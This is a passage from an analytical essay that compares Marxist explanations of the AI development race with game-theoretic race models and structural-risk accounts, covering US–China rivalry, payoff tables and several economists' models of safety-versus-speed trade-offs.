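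Alexander thinks it entirely plausible that the restrictions stimulated Chinese research, much as the loss of natural rubber in the Second World War pushed the United States to develop synthetic rubber. DeepSeek's model then alarmed Americans because the company had built it with fewer advanced chips. Two days after the model's release, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data-labelling company Scale AI, wrote to President Trump about how to "win the AI war". He wanted the government to spend more and to put more of the money into computing. Much of the US military was a client of Scale AI, so the company stood to profit from his advice.

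Sabiu, in *Intensifying AI Competition*, compares such appeals to those of American carmakers in the 1980s, who praised free enterprise while lobbying for limits on Japanese imports. Krist WM, in *The Gamble*, gives rivalry between states less weight, arguing that DeepSeek caused a shock mainly because investors feared that American AI companies were overvalued. The fall in Nvidia's share price supports this, but Wang's letter shows how quickly a problem for investors became a matter of national security.

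Alexander also describes growing military demand. At an investment summit in March 2025, the drone manufacturer Adam Bry said that Ukraine was using up a million drones a year. He argued that the US military should spend about as much on small drones as the whole civilian market, which he put in the single-digit billions of dollars. By the start of 2025, according to Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs*, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all dropped the opposition to military uses of AI that they held a year earlier. But a few billion dollars is very little beside the hundreds of billions that the big technology companies are investing in 2026, so military orders can't explain that spending. If rivalry with China speeds up the labs, it probably does so more by making the government permissive than by increasing its orders.

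In a note to the article, Alexander criticises the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, whose *The Eye of the Master* (2023) is perhaps the best-known Marxist history of AI. Pasquinelli argues that AI grew out of attempts to measure, divide and copy human labour. Alexander calls this an important contribution but says it neglects the state and the competition between "many masters" on which accumulation depends. The criticism is fair if one wants to explain why companies and governments are in such a hurry. But Pasquinelli was mainly asking why the technology takes the form it does, and competition may matter less to that question, since an employer without rivals might also have wanted to copy workers' skills.

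### Whether China follows a different logic

Alexander and Sabiu see the same fusion of state and capital in the United States and China, but Lu Zhoulai, a professor at China's National Innovation Institute, sees two different systems. In a speech published as *AI技术加速，可能成为资本主义完美的爆破点* ("AI acceleration may become capitalism's perfect detonation point"), Lu (2026) argues that American AI is accelerating under the pressure of profit, monopoly and geopolitical rivalry, and may bring down the capitalist system. According to the publisher's summary, Lu holds that capital drives AI in the United States and national strategy drives it in China, and that this gives the Chinese state more non-market tools for dealing with the risks.

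Some evidence supports this. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. Since 2023 companies have needed official approval to offer many generative AI services to the public. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through industry and public services, not for building the most capable model.

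But much of the money and nearly all of the leading models come from for-profit companies. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each planned to invest more than $10 billion in 2025, and a hedge fund owns DeepSeek. Lu also lists national security among the aims of the Chinese strategy. Cliff would have cited this as support, since in his theory outside pressure determines a state's strategy. Chinese officials can stop a share sale more easily than American officials, but they may be no freer to let the rival country get ahead.

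Even if Lu's claim is entirely right, it creates a problem for Marxists. If strategy drives one country and capital drives the other, and both are racing, then a country can evidently race without capital driving it.

### The nuclear arms race as a test

At the same summit, Bry compared military AI to nuclear weapons. He said the only world worse than one where both you and your adversary have them is one where only your adversary does. That reasoning doesn't involve profit, and it would apply equally to a state ruled by a king or a communist party.

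The nuclear arms race tests the theory because one side had no private capital. Stalin ordered a crash programme within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. That autumn, a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government not to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. President Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he went ahead. American companies did much of the work, but profit was hardly the reason, since DuPont, which built the first large plutonium reactors, agreed to a fee of one dollar.

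China's bomb is an even harder case for the Marxist explanation. The Soviet Union withdrew its help with the project in 1959, China tested a bomb anyway in 1964, and in 1969 the two countries' troops fought on their border. Neither country had a stock market or any important private industrialists.

Either capitalism is not necessary for a race of this kind, or Marxists have to widen the concept of capital until it covers the Soviet Union and Mao's China. Cliff's followers widened it. Binns's *Understanding the New Cold War* (1983) treats armaments and military competition as an essential part of post-war capitalism "both west and east". The historian E. P. Thompson instead argued in 1980 that the two blocs' weapons programmes had acquired a momentum of their own, which he called "exterminism" and did not think class interests could explain. Harman objected that this would leave the struggle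 against war to people of good will from all classes, but that is a complaint about Thompson's politics and does not show that his explanation was wrong.

The best Marxist reply is that modern arms races differ from older ones. In the third century BC, the kings who divided up Alexander's empire built larger and larger war galleys to outdo each other. They needed timber, treasure and oarsmen, but they did not have to transform how their subjects worked. Stalin, by contrast, had to industrialize a farming country within a generation because industrial powers surrounded it. On this view, capitalism created a world in which military strength depends on constantly rising productivity, and even a state that abolishes private property faces the same pressure. Krist WM reads Stalin's Five-Year Plans and Mao's Great Leap Forward as attempts by "red" elites to compete in a global technological race.

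This is a good account of where the pressure came from, but it relies mostly on industry. Once several countries have industrial economies and fear each other, the pressure seems to continue even if nobody owns shares. *Alex Callinicos on State and Capital* notes that Cliff's explanation of Soviet growth rests on the "international state system". A non-Marxist could accept such an explanation. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, for example, treats economic and military competition as similar pressures without deriving either from capital.

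The nuclear race also ended differently from competition among firms. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and then shrank for the rest of the Cold War, while the Soviet stockpile kept growing until it reached about 40,000 in 1986. The United States kept improving its missiles, but it let the Soviet Union build more warheads and did not suffer for it. A cotton mill that let its rivals undercut it for twenty years would have closed. Beyond a certain number, additional weapons are of little further use. It is uncertain whether AI has such a point, because a more capable model may be useful for almost anything, including building the next one.

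Extending the concept from firms to states makes it much less precise. In a workshop or a funding round, one can measure what a firm loses by holding back, in shillings or as a percentage of its shares. What a state loses depends largely on what its officials believe about another state. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellites soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles.

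It also becomes harder to say what would end the race. Phenomenal World (2025) sets out the usual choice: cooperation can solve problems such as war if competition between states causes them, but if capitalism causes them, they will last as long as capitalism does. Cliff's theory is bleaker because it implies that a country that abolished private capital on its own would still have to accumulate, as Russia did. A socialist government in Washington would therefore have to keep racing until its rivals changed too, unless it reached an agreement with them, as a capitalist government would also need to do.

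### China as a reason not to slow down

The US government has used rivalry with China to argue against regulating AI as well as against pausing it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. The order described a race with adversaries that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a White House accord that left them largely to police themselves, and Trump vowed the same day not to "stifle" the technology (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

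Companies use the argument too. OpenAI and its partners promoted Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, as a way to keep America ahead. Sabiu calls the plan a bid for subsidies, although most of the money was to come from private investors.

Vance's question to Douthat is a serious one. If China carried on, an American pause might give it the lead and leave the world no safer. This objection applies to pausing alone, but not to a joint pause that each side could verify. It is also weaker against a short delay than against a long one. Lu puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 70% and China's at about 25%, so the United States has room for a short delay.

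The American government has not always put competition with China first. In 2025 it dropped a rule that would have required special approval for many exports of AI chips, after lobbying by Nvidia, for which China was the largest market outside the United States. Alexander takes this as a sign that the American state still has to negotiate with its own big companies. That December, Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while critics replied that they would help China catch up. The decision fits Harman's account, in which exporters and generals quarrel over policy, better than Bukharin's, in which the nation acts as a single trust that would not sell its main rival the means to compete.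 Though the administration was willing to risk strengthening China to sell chips, it has so far refused to take a similar risk to slow AI development.

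## Game-theoretic models of the race

Bry's remark about nuclear weapons is a ranking of outcomes. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, starts from such rankings. In a race model, economists assign numbers to the outcomes and calculate what each developer would do. Economists published several models of the AI race in 2026. Most of them lead to the Marxist conclusion that firms race even though all would gain by slowing down, but without using a theory of capital.

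### Two labs and a payoff table

Suppose two labs divide a market worth 100, and each can develop its models slowly or fast. If they go at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one goes fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each lab that goes fast also has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that wipes out both labs. A lab's payoff is its share of the market multiplied by the chance that no disaster happens, so a lab that goes fast alone can expect 80 × 0.9 = 72.

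| | Lab B goes slow | Lab B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A goes slow | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 18, B gets 72 |
| Lab A goes fast | A gets 72, B gets 18 | A gets 40.5, B gets 40.5 |

Lab A does better by going fast whatever Lab B does. It gets 72 instead of 50 if B is slow, and 40.5 instead of 18 if B is fast. B faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 40.5, although they would have got 50 each if both had gone slow. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

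The result changes if speed is more dangerous. The next table keeps everything else the same, so two slow labs still get 50 each.

| Chance that a fast lab causes a disaster | Fast lab, rival slow | Slow lab, rival fast | Each lab, both fast | What the labs do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 18 | 40.5 | Both race |
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 12.5 | Both race or both hold back |
| 70% | 24 | 6 | 4.5 | Both hold back |

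At 50%, a lab prefers to go slow if its rival goes slow and to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on what each lab expects the other to do. At 70%, a lab is better off going slow even if its rival races.

Axios and many others call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, but in this example the label fits only if the labs believe the danger is fairly low. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the label and lets readers enter their own estimates of the probability of doom. The label matters because labs in a prisoner's dilemma need someone to enforce their agreement, whereas in a stag hunt they need only a good reason to trust each other.

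### The 2013 model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first well-known model of the AI race, was published before any lab sold a chatbot. It models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

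A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that value is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with µ, because a higher µ makes capability matter more to winning than cutting safety does.

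Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when all teams know everyone's. The percentages below come from putting µ = 2 and *e* = 1 into their formulas.

| Probability of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone knows every team's | 42% | 67% |

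The danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on its distance from the second team, and it takes almost none when that team is close behind. Adding teams nearly always increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

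The model's main weakness is that each team chooses only once. A team cannot respond when a rival speeds up, so information can only affect how much safety it gives up. The model also treats enmity (*e*) as a feeling that trust could reduce. For a Marxist, two firms that sell to the same customers are enemies however well their leaders get on, and *e* would fall only if the loser lost less. Merging the teams, which the three researchers also recommend, would reduce that loss.

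### Gan's model

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much competition might speed up the labs. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5% and lets each lab choose a constant share for capability research.

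A lab tries to maximise this payoff:

**e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)**

The first factor is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe. *H* is the industry's cumulative hazard over the whole period, and an *H* of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe. The second factor reduces the value of profits that arrive late. *T* is the month in which the lab finishes, and *r* is its monthly discount rate. In the brackets, *B* is what every surviving lab is worth, Π is an extra prize for the commercial leader, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning it.

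That chance depends partly on who finishes first. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards arriving early. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. In a race between three labs, a lab that finishes a year before both its rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

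### The racing hurdle

Gan then calculates how much safer an extra month must make the takeoff before a lab will accept the delay. A lab that slows down by itself removes danger only from its own models, which account for one *N*th of the industry's total if there are *N* labs. The month costs it *r* in delayed profits. It also costs κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* in worse odds of winning, where π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the cut in hazard per month that the lab requires, which Gan calls the racing hurdle:

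**Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

Under a common rule, all labs wait together. One of them wins the prize whatever the date, so waiting doesn't change any lab's odds. Since the labs as a group also bear all of the danger they create, the hurdle is then only *r*.

Gan assumes three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth half the industry's value. The racing hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 0.75% + 7.5%, which is about 8.3% a month. This is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule, which is 0.25%. If the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a racing lab would accept a month's delay by itself only if a month's delay by all three would cut that probability to about 73%. Under a common rule, a cut to 74.94% would be enough.

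Most of the racing hurdle comes from the contest for the prize, which contributes 7.5 points. Each lab's disregard for the danger it imposes on the others adds 0.5, and ordinary impatience for profit adds the remaining 0.25. With only one lab, only the impatience term remains, so the other two terms measure the difference between a monopolist and a firm with rivals.

### What Gan finds

The table shows how the labs behave in Gan's main scenario.

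| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that allows at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

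The 6% figure requires the labs to stop nearly all capability research for almost six years. With a one-year delay, which is closer to what a government might impose, the chance of a catastrophe is almost 50%.

Adding labs speeds up the race because each new lab is another rival that might take the prize, and because each lab bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. The hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two labs to 10.6% with four. Gan assumes here that each new lab brings its own computing power and that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same.

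In Gan's model, restraint by one lab achieves little. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the common rule would bring. If every lab must increase its safety work to 25% of its computing power, the labs respond by racing harder, and the probability falls only to 54%. Gan therefore concludes that the White House Accord, which lets each company set its own speed, will not slow the race.

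Open publication works much better in the model. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also speed up all the others and add to the danger from all of them, so each lab would take the whole danger into account. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced. Gan points out that real publication comes late, leaves out private research and helps foreign rivals.

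### How far to trust the numbers

Gan assumed the model's inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% research share is also an assumption, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would arrive at it. The model therefore shows how strong a contest for a prize would have to be for labs facing that much danger to still race that hard. It cannot show that such a contest drives real labs.

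When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The common rule then cuts the probability from 25% to 3.8%.

How much the contest matters also depends on which cause is removed first. In the 75% scenario, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the labs have started to count all the danger they create closes only 39%. Because the two causes multiply each other, neither percentage is the contest's true share. The average of the two percentages is 65% in this scenario and 44% in the 25% scenario.

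If the probability of catastrophe is below about 12%, impatience and disregard for the danger to others are enough in the model to explain why labs spend half their computing power on capability research, even without a commercial contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe were 5% to 10%, though the probability should be higher for a full-speed takeoff. If lab leaders privately believe numbers like these, a fierce commercial contest may be a less important cause than either Gan's main scenario or the Marxist account suggests. Rivals would still matter, because a lab without any would bear all the danger it created and so go more slowly.

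### When firms hold back by themselves

The labs in Gan's model choose their speed once and receive their reward at the end. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms earn profits throughout, observe each other and can change speed at any time. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. When the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

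Their results have the same pattern as the payoff tables. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot permanently keep to the speed of safety together. Above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Between these cutoffs, the firms may either race or pace. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The gap between them is (1 − *g*)β, so firms get stuck in an avoidable race only because one firm's progress hurts the other.

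A firm that slows down alone can lose very little. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, while one that keeps racing earns 0.3448. This 1.5% difference is enough to keep both firms racing.

This result is a difficulty for any Marxist who holds that firms competing for profit can never restrain themselves. The firms in the model hold back without a government or any concern for the public, as long as the danger to their own profits is large enough. But in the model both firms know exactly how large the danger is and how far safety research has got. Real labs disagree about both, and a lab that underestimates the danger will race when the firms in the model would not.

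Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its internal models for some months can build a lead before its rival responds. Outside evaluators working inside the labs would help by shortening that time. In the 2013 model, by contrast, information adds to the danger, but the teams there can't respond to each other. When firms can see a rival speed up and do the same, the rival has less reason to try. The newer assumption better fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which respond to each other's releases within weeks.

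Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that when the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, every firm keeps racing even though it expects the technology to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The same article suggests that a lab may sincerely want regulation for selfish reasons, because a rule that binds every lab relieves the pressure on it.

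The three economists are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by a single firm. They find that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one lab leads the others to slow down only if the prize is large compared with what every survivor keeps. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The main scenario lies exactly on the boundary between these cases. Nobody has measured the prize, so theory alone can't settle whether other labs would slow down or speed up if one lab slowed down.

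*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 role-playing games in which participants acted as governments and AI companies. The companies usually raced, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it less priority internally. Cooperation was rare unless a government imposed it. The players had no money at stake and the evidence is the organisers' recollections, so it is suggestive at best. But several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, which casts some doubt on models that reward a single winner.

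### Elster, Cohen and the use of game theory

If economists can derive the AI race from a payoff table, Marxists may not need a separate theory of it. "Marxism, functionalism, and game theory", by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, raised a broader version of this issue and was published with several replies in Theory and Society (1982). Elster argued that game theory was invaluable for studying exploitation, struggle and alliances. He complained that nearly all Marxists rejected it and relied instead on functional explanations, which explain something by its useful effects.

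A Marxist who says that labs race because capital needs new places to grow is giving a functional explanation. Elster would ask which people act on that need, what they want and why they do not act differently. Biologists can explain a bird's wing by its usefulness because natural selection favours birds with useful wings. Elster thought that societies have no comparable mechanism, and that Marxists who reasoned this way had therefore explained nothing.

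The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in the same issue that Marx's theory of history consists of functional explanations and cannot do without them. As Left Voice quotes him, the economic structure "has the function of developing the productive forces", and law and politics have the function of stabilising that structure. He thought game theory could help with particular class struggles but not with these central claims, which concern the conditions that shape people's behaviour rather than the behaviour itself.

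Cohen also denied that one must know the mechanism before accepting an explanation. Naturalists before Darwin had good grounds to believe that birds have hollow bones because such bones help them fly, even though they could not say how this usefulness had produced the bones. Roemer (1986), in *Analytical Marxism*, a collection with essays by both men, reduces their dispute to this point. Both thought that historical change works through the rational behaviour of individuals, but they disagreed about whether an event counts as explained before anyone has found the mechanism.

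Other Marxists objected to Elster's individualism. Mandel found it odd to reduce everything to individual actions and beliefs in the name of a doctrine that treats history as a history of class struggles. Levine, Sober and Wright, in *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, also criticised this reduction, but were sympathetic to the idea that Marxism is distinctive in its substance and not its method. If that idea is right, a Marxist can use a payoff table without abandoning what is distinctive in Marxism.

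Elster is more persuasive than Cohen about competition between firms. Marx explained the spread of new machines by what an owner loses by keeping the old ones, rather than by their usefulness to capitalism as a whole, and his figures convert easily into a payoff table. The dispute matters more for claims about governments. A Marxist who says that the US government refuses to slow AI because a slowdown would harm accumulation still has to show how that harm changes what officials do, for example through lobbying or fear of a recession. Cohen would let the claim stand while others look for the mechanism, but until they find one, the claim is hard to distinguish from the simpler view that officials are afraid of China.

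### "The AI Layoff Trap"

A model of automation from March 2026 is so close to Marx that it can help show whether game theory and Marxism differ in more than vocabulary. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that can replace their workers with AI. The workers are also customers, so each layoff reduces spending on the industry's products. In an industry of *N* firms, the firm that lays off a worker keeps the whole saving but bears only 1/*N* of the lost sales.

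Suppose ten firms can each save $40 a day by replacing a worker, and each replacement costs the industry $50 a day in sales, spread evenly among them. A firm that replaces one worker saves $40 and loses $5, so it gains $35. If all ten do so, each saves $40 but loses $50, so the owners of each firm lose $10 a day in profit and the replaced workers lose their wages. A firm that refused while the other nine went ahead would lose $45, so this is again a prisoner's dilemma.

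In the general model, each further task is harder to automate. With seven firms and the paper's illustrative values, the model's formulas imply that each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although the firms' total profit would be highest at 35%. A monopolist would stop at 35%, because it would bear all the lost sales itself. Voluntary agreements fail because each firm gains by automating, regardless of what the others do. A tax on profits doesn't help either, because it takes the same proportion of a firm's profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level doesn't change. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating the task causes other firms, removes the problem completely.

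Ganz wrote in Unpopular Front that the paper is "just Marx's concept of coercive competition put in the language of conventional economics", but added that its particular problem, a fall in consumer demand, is closer to the one that worried John Maynard Keynes. Marx also noticed this problem, remarking in the *Grundrisse* that each capitalist wants his own workers to save but not other employers' workers, because they are his customers.

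The two theories differ on what happens to a firm that refuses to automate. In the layoff model, it earns less than its rivals, but nothing drives it out of business, and the main version of the model keeps the number of firms constant. In Marx's account, it eventually closes, which leaves fewer and larger firms. According to the layoff model, this concentration would reduce the problem, because a larger firm bears a larger share of the damage it causes.

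They also lead to different remedies. If the right tax would remove the harm, capitalism needs to be corrected rather than replaced. Ganz calls the tax "milquetoast" and would rather have society coordinate investment. But the paper's argument for the tax is sound given its assumptions, and Ganz does not show that the tax would fail. He comes closer to an objection when he notes that countries also fear falling behind each other. A government that fears this may be unwilling to tax automation for the same reason a firm is unwilling to forgo it.

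Ganz also draws on the economist James Crotty, who combined Marx's view of competition with Keynes's view of an uncertain economy. Crotty described "competitively coerced" investment, in which a firm may doubt that a new technology will be profitable but fears what will happen if its rivals adopt it first. Such a firm might hold back if it knew that its rivals would too. It resembles a lab in the stag hunt more than a firm in the layoff trap, which wants to automate whatever its rivals do. If Crotty's description fits the labs, they could reach an agreement more easily than the layoff model implies.

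### What the models take as given

Race models take the prize and the number of players as given, while Marxists try to explain where both come from. In their account, the prize is so large partly because AI might replace a great deal of paid labour, and the players are the organisations that could attract enough capital to take part. A modeller can study how a given set of labs will behave without this history, but needs it to explain what would change the prize or produce a different set of labs.

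Gan's payoff also includes no revenue from customers before the end of the takeoff, and no lab in the model has to raise money, though the Marxist account puts these factors first. Every lab's computing power doubles every six months, even if the lab has almost stopped its research. Adding investors, who charge a lagging lab more for capital, would probably raise the racing hurdle.

Adding revenue to these models could make labs race either less or more. A lab that moved computing power from research to serving customers would earn more immediately, which is a reason to slow down, but it might later lose those customers to a better model. Gan acknowledges that revenue from services could change the result. Fudenberg and Koh include profits earned during the race, and the firms in their model sometimes race and sometimes hold back.

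Gan also implicitly assumes patient investors by using a discount rate of 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year. Investors in risky companies usually expect much more. At 20% a year, with all else equal, the racing hurdle would rise from 8.3% to 12.5% a month. The hurdle under a common rule would rise proportionally much more, from 0.25% to about 1.7%. Impatient investors would therefore hurry even a group of labs that no longer competed with one another. This supports the Marxists who believe that capital has a drive to grow which competition only passes on.

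Economists can fairly reply that any calculation requires holding some things constant. Marxist writers have not estimated how much more slowly a merged industry would develop AI, or how many rivals it takes to create the pressure they describe. Gan's estimates may be wrong, but a critic can see which assumption to change and how that would affect the result.

### Where the predictions part

Both approaches predict that one lab acting alone will achieve little and that a few well-meaning executives cannot stop the race, but their predictions differ in other situations.

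| If this happened | Race models predict | The Marxist account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Investors became much less willing to fund AI, but the final prize stayed the same | Little change in Gan's model, where computing power grows at a fixed rate | A much slower race |
| Governments took over the labs and still wanted to win | The same race, if governments valued victory as much as investors do | A slower race, unless military rivalry took the place of the market |
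| Every lab published its findings at once | Labs slow to the pace of a common rule | Investors stop paying for research that rivals get free, and competition moves to chips and customers |
| Labs agreed that the danger was very high | Firms hold back without a government, according to Fudenberg and Koh | Firms continue until the danger affects their costs or their share price |

Marxists are themselves divided about public ownership, and Cliff's followers would side with the models here.

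The September appeals are relevant to the last row, but they fit both explanations. The heads of several labs described the danger as serious and still asked for a slowdown that would include their rivals. A Marxist would expect this, and so would Fudenberg and Koh if the labs' estimate of the danger falls in the middle range, where a firm holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same. Separating the two explanations would require the labs' estimates of the danger to their own profits, which they do not publish.

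A shortage of funding would be easier to observe, especially at a smaller lab that has to raise money every year. If such a lab kept up its frontier research while its funding shrank, the hope of a distant prize and the founders' beliefs could explain its behaviour equally well, and both could explain it better than the need to satisfy investors.

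## Structural-risk accounts

Some non-Marxist writers, mostly political scientists and AI safety researchers, also ask where the incentives for dangerous behaviour in a race model come from. Like Marxists, they think replacing the people in charge would often change little. But they blame competition in general, and most of them treat capitalism as only one example of it.

### Accident, misuse and structure

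Researchers often sort the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system does something its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, someone uses a working system to do harm, for example by faking a recording of a politician. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, the faulty machine or the malicious user. They wanted to add a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect the technology.

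European railways before 1914 may have changed incentives in this way. Armies travelled by interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this constraint helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive governments into a world war, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways contributed.

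Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018 is an example of existing incentives making a technology more dangerous. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but later investigations found a longer chain of causes:

1. Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects.
2. The engineers felt pressure to impress the chief executive, and they feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars.
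3. They switched off the emergency brake.
4. The car detected the victim early enough to stop, but it did not brake.

A Marxist could describe the Uber case in almost the same words, since it involves rival firms, a threat to withdraw funding and an abandoned safety measure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one person acted differently. The Uber case fits that claim less clearly, because the chief executive could have relieved the pressure on the engineers by guaranteeing the unit's budget, without any change in the market.

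The two explanations differ more over why the problem persists. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want regulation and legal liability, and they think the biggest obstacle within a country is usually that regulators lack resources and competence. A Marxist would explain that weakness by pointing to the companies that lobby to keep regulators weak.

### Choices that competition takes back

Allan Dafoe had described the general mechanism in a 2015 article on technological determinism. Critics of determinism point out that people can refuse a technology. Dafoe accepted that they can, for a time, but argued that economic and military competition still limits what happens on a large scale. The argument has four steps:

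1. A new technology gives every group a choice.
2. One group adopts it and gains an economic or military advantage.
3. The other groups adopt it too, or lose resources to the one that did.
4. Eventually the technology is almost everywhere, whatever most groups wanted.

By 2025 Dafoe was working on safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that technology "merely opens the door" and that competition "forces us through".

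Japan's history fits these steps. From the 1630s its rulers restricted foreign trade and the making of guns, and for two centuries this did them little harm because no rival threatened them. In 1853 an American commander arrived with steam warships and demanded access to Japanese ports. Within twenty years Japan had its first railway and a conscript army. Dafoe's theory therefore allows for long delays, so it is consistent with a company like Apple staying out of the race without suffering for it so far.

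The blogger Scott Alexander gave a broader version of the idea in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" uses the name for whatever makes modern civilisation so cruel. Alexander uses it for a trap in which people competing for something get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest copy them or disappear. Eventually everyone left has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead of where they started.

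One of Scott Alexander's examples is an island that can feed ten thousand rats, who like to make art. A few rats give up art to spend more time looking for food, and fewer of them die in each generation. After a while no rat makes art, although none of them wanted that result. Capitalism is only one example in his list, which also includes arms races, farming and cancer. Alexander writes that he knows very little about Marx, but that Marx seems to have understood the trap well, and that people who reduce him to a complaint about greed do him a disservice.

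Marx's example is not quite a trap of this kind, because his employers end up with the same gain as before while their customers pay 9d for an article that used to cost 12d. Competition does harm in Scott Alexander's sense only when firms can gain by giving up something that customers and workers can't protect. Safety testing is probably one such thing, because customers can't easily tell how carefully a lab has tested a model, and most of the people a disaster would hurt are not customers.

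Scott Alexander lists four things that limit such traps: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three. He eventually hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values and is too powerful for anyone to outcompete. This is an awkward remedy for the AI race, since a lab that shares this hope has a reason to build the superintelligence first.

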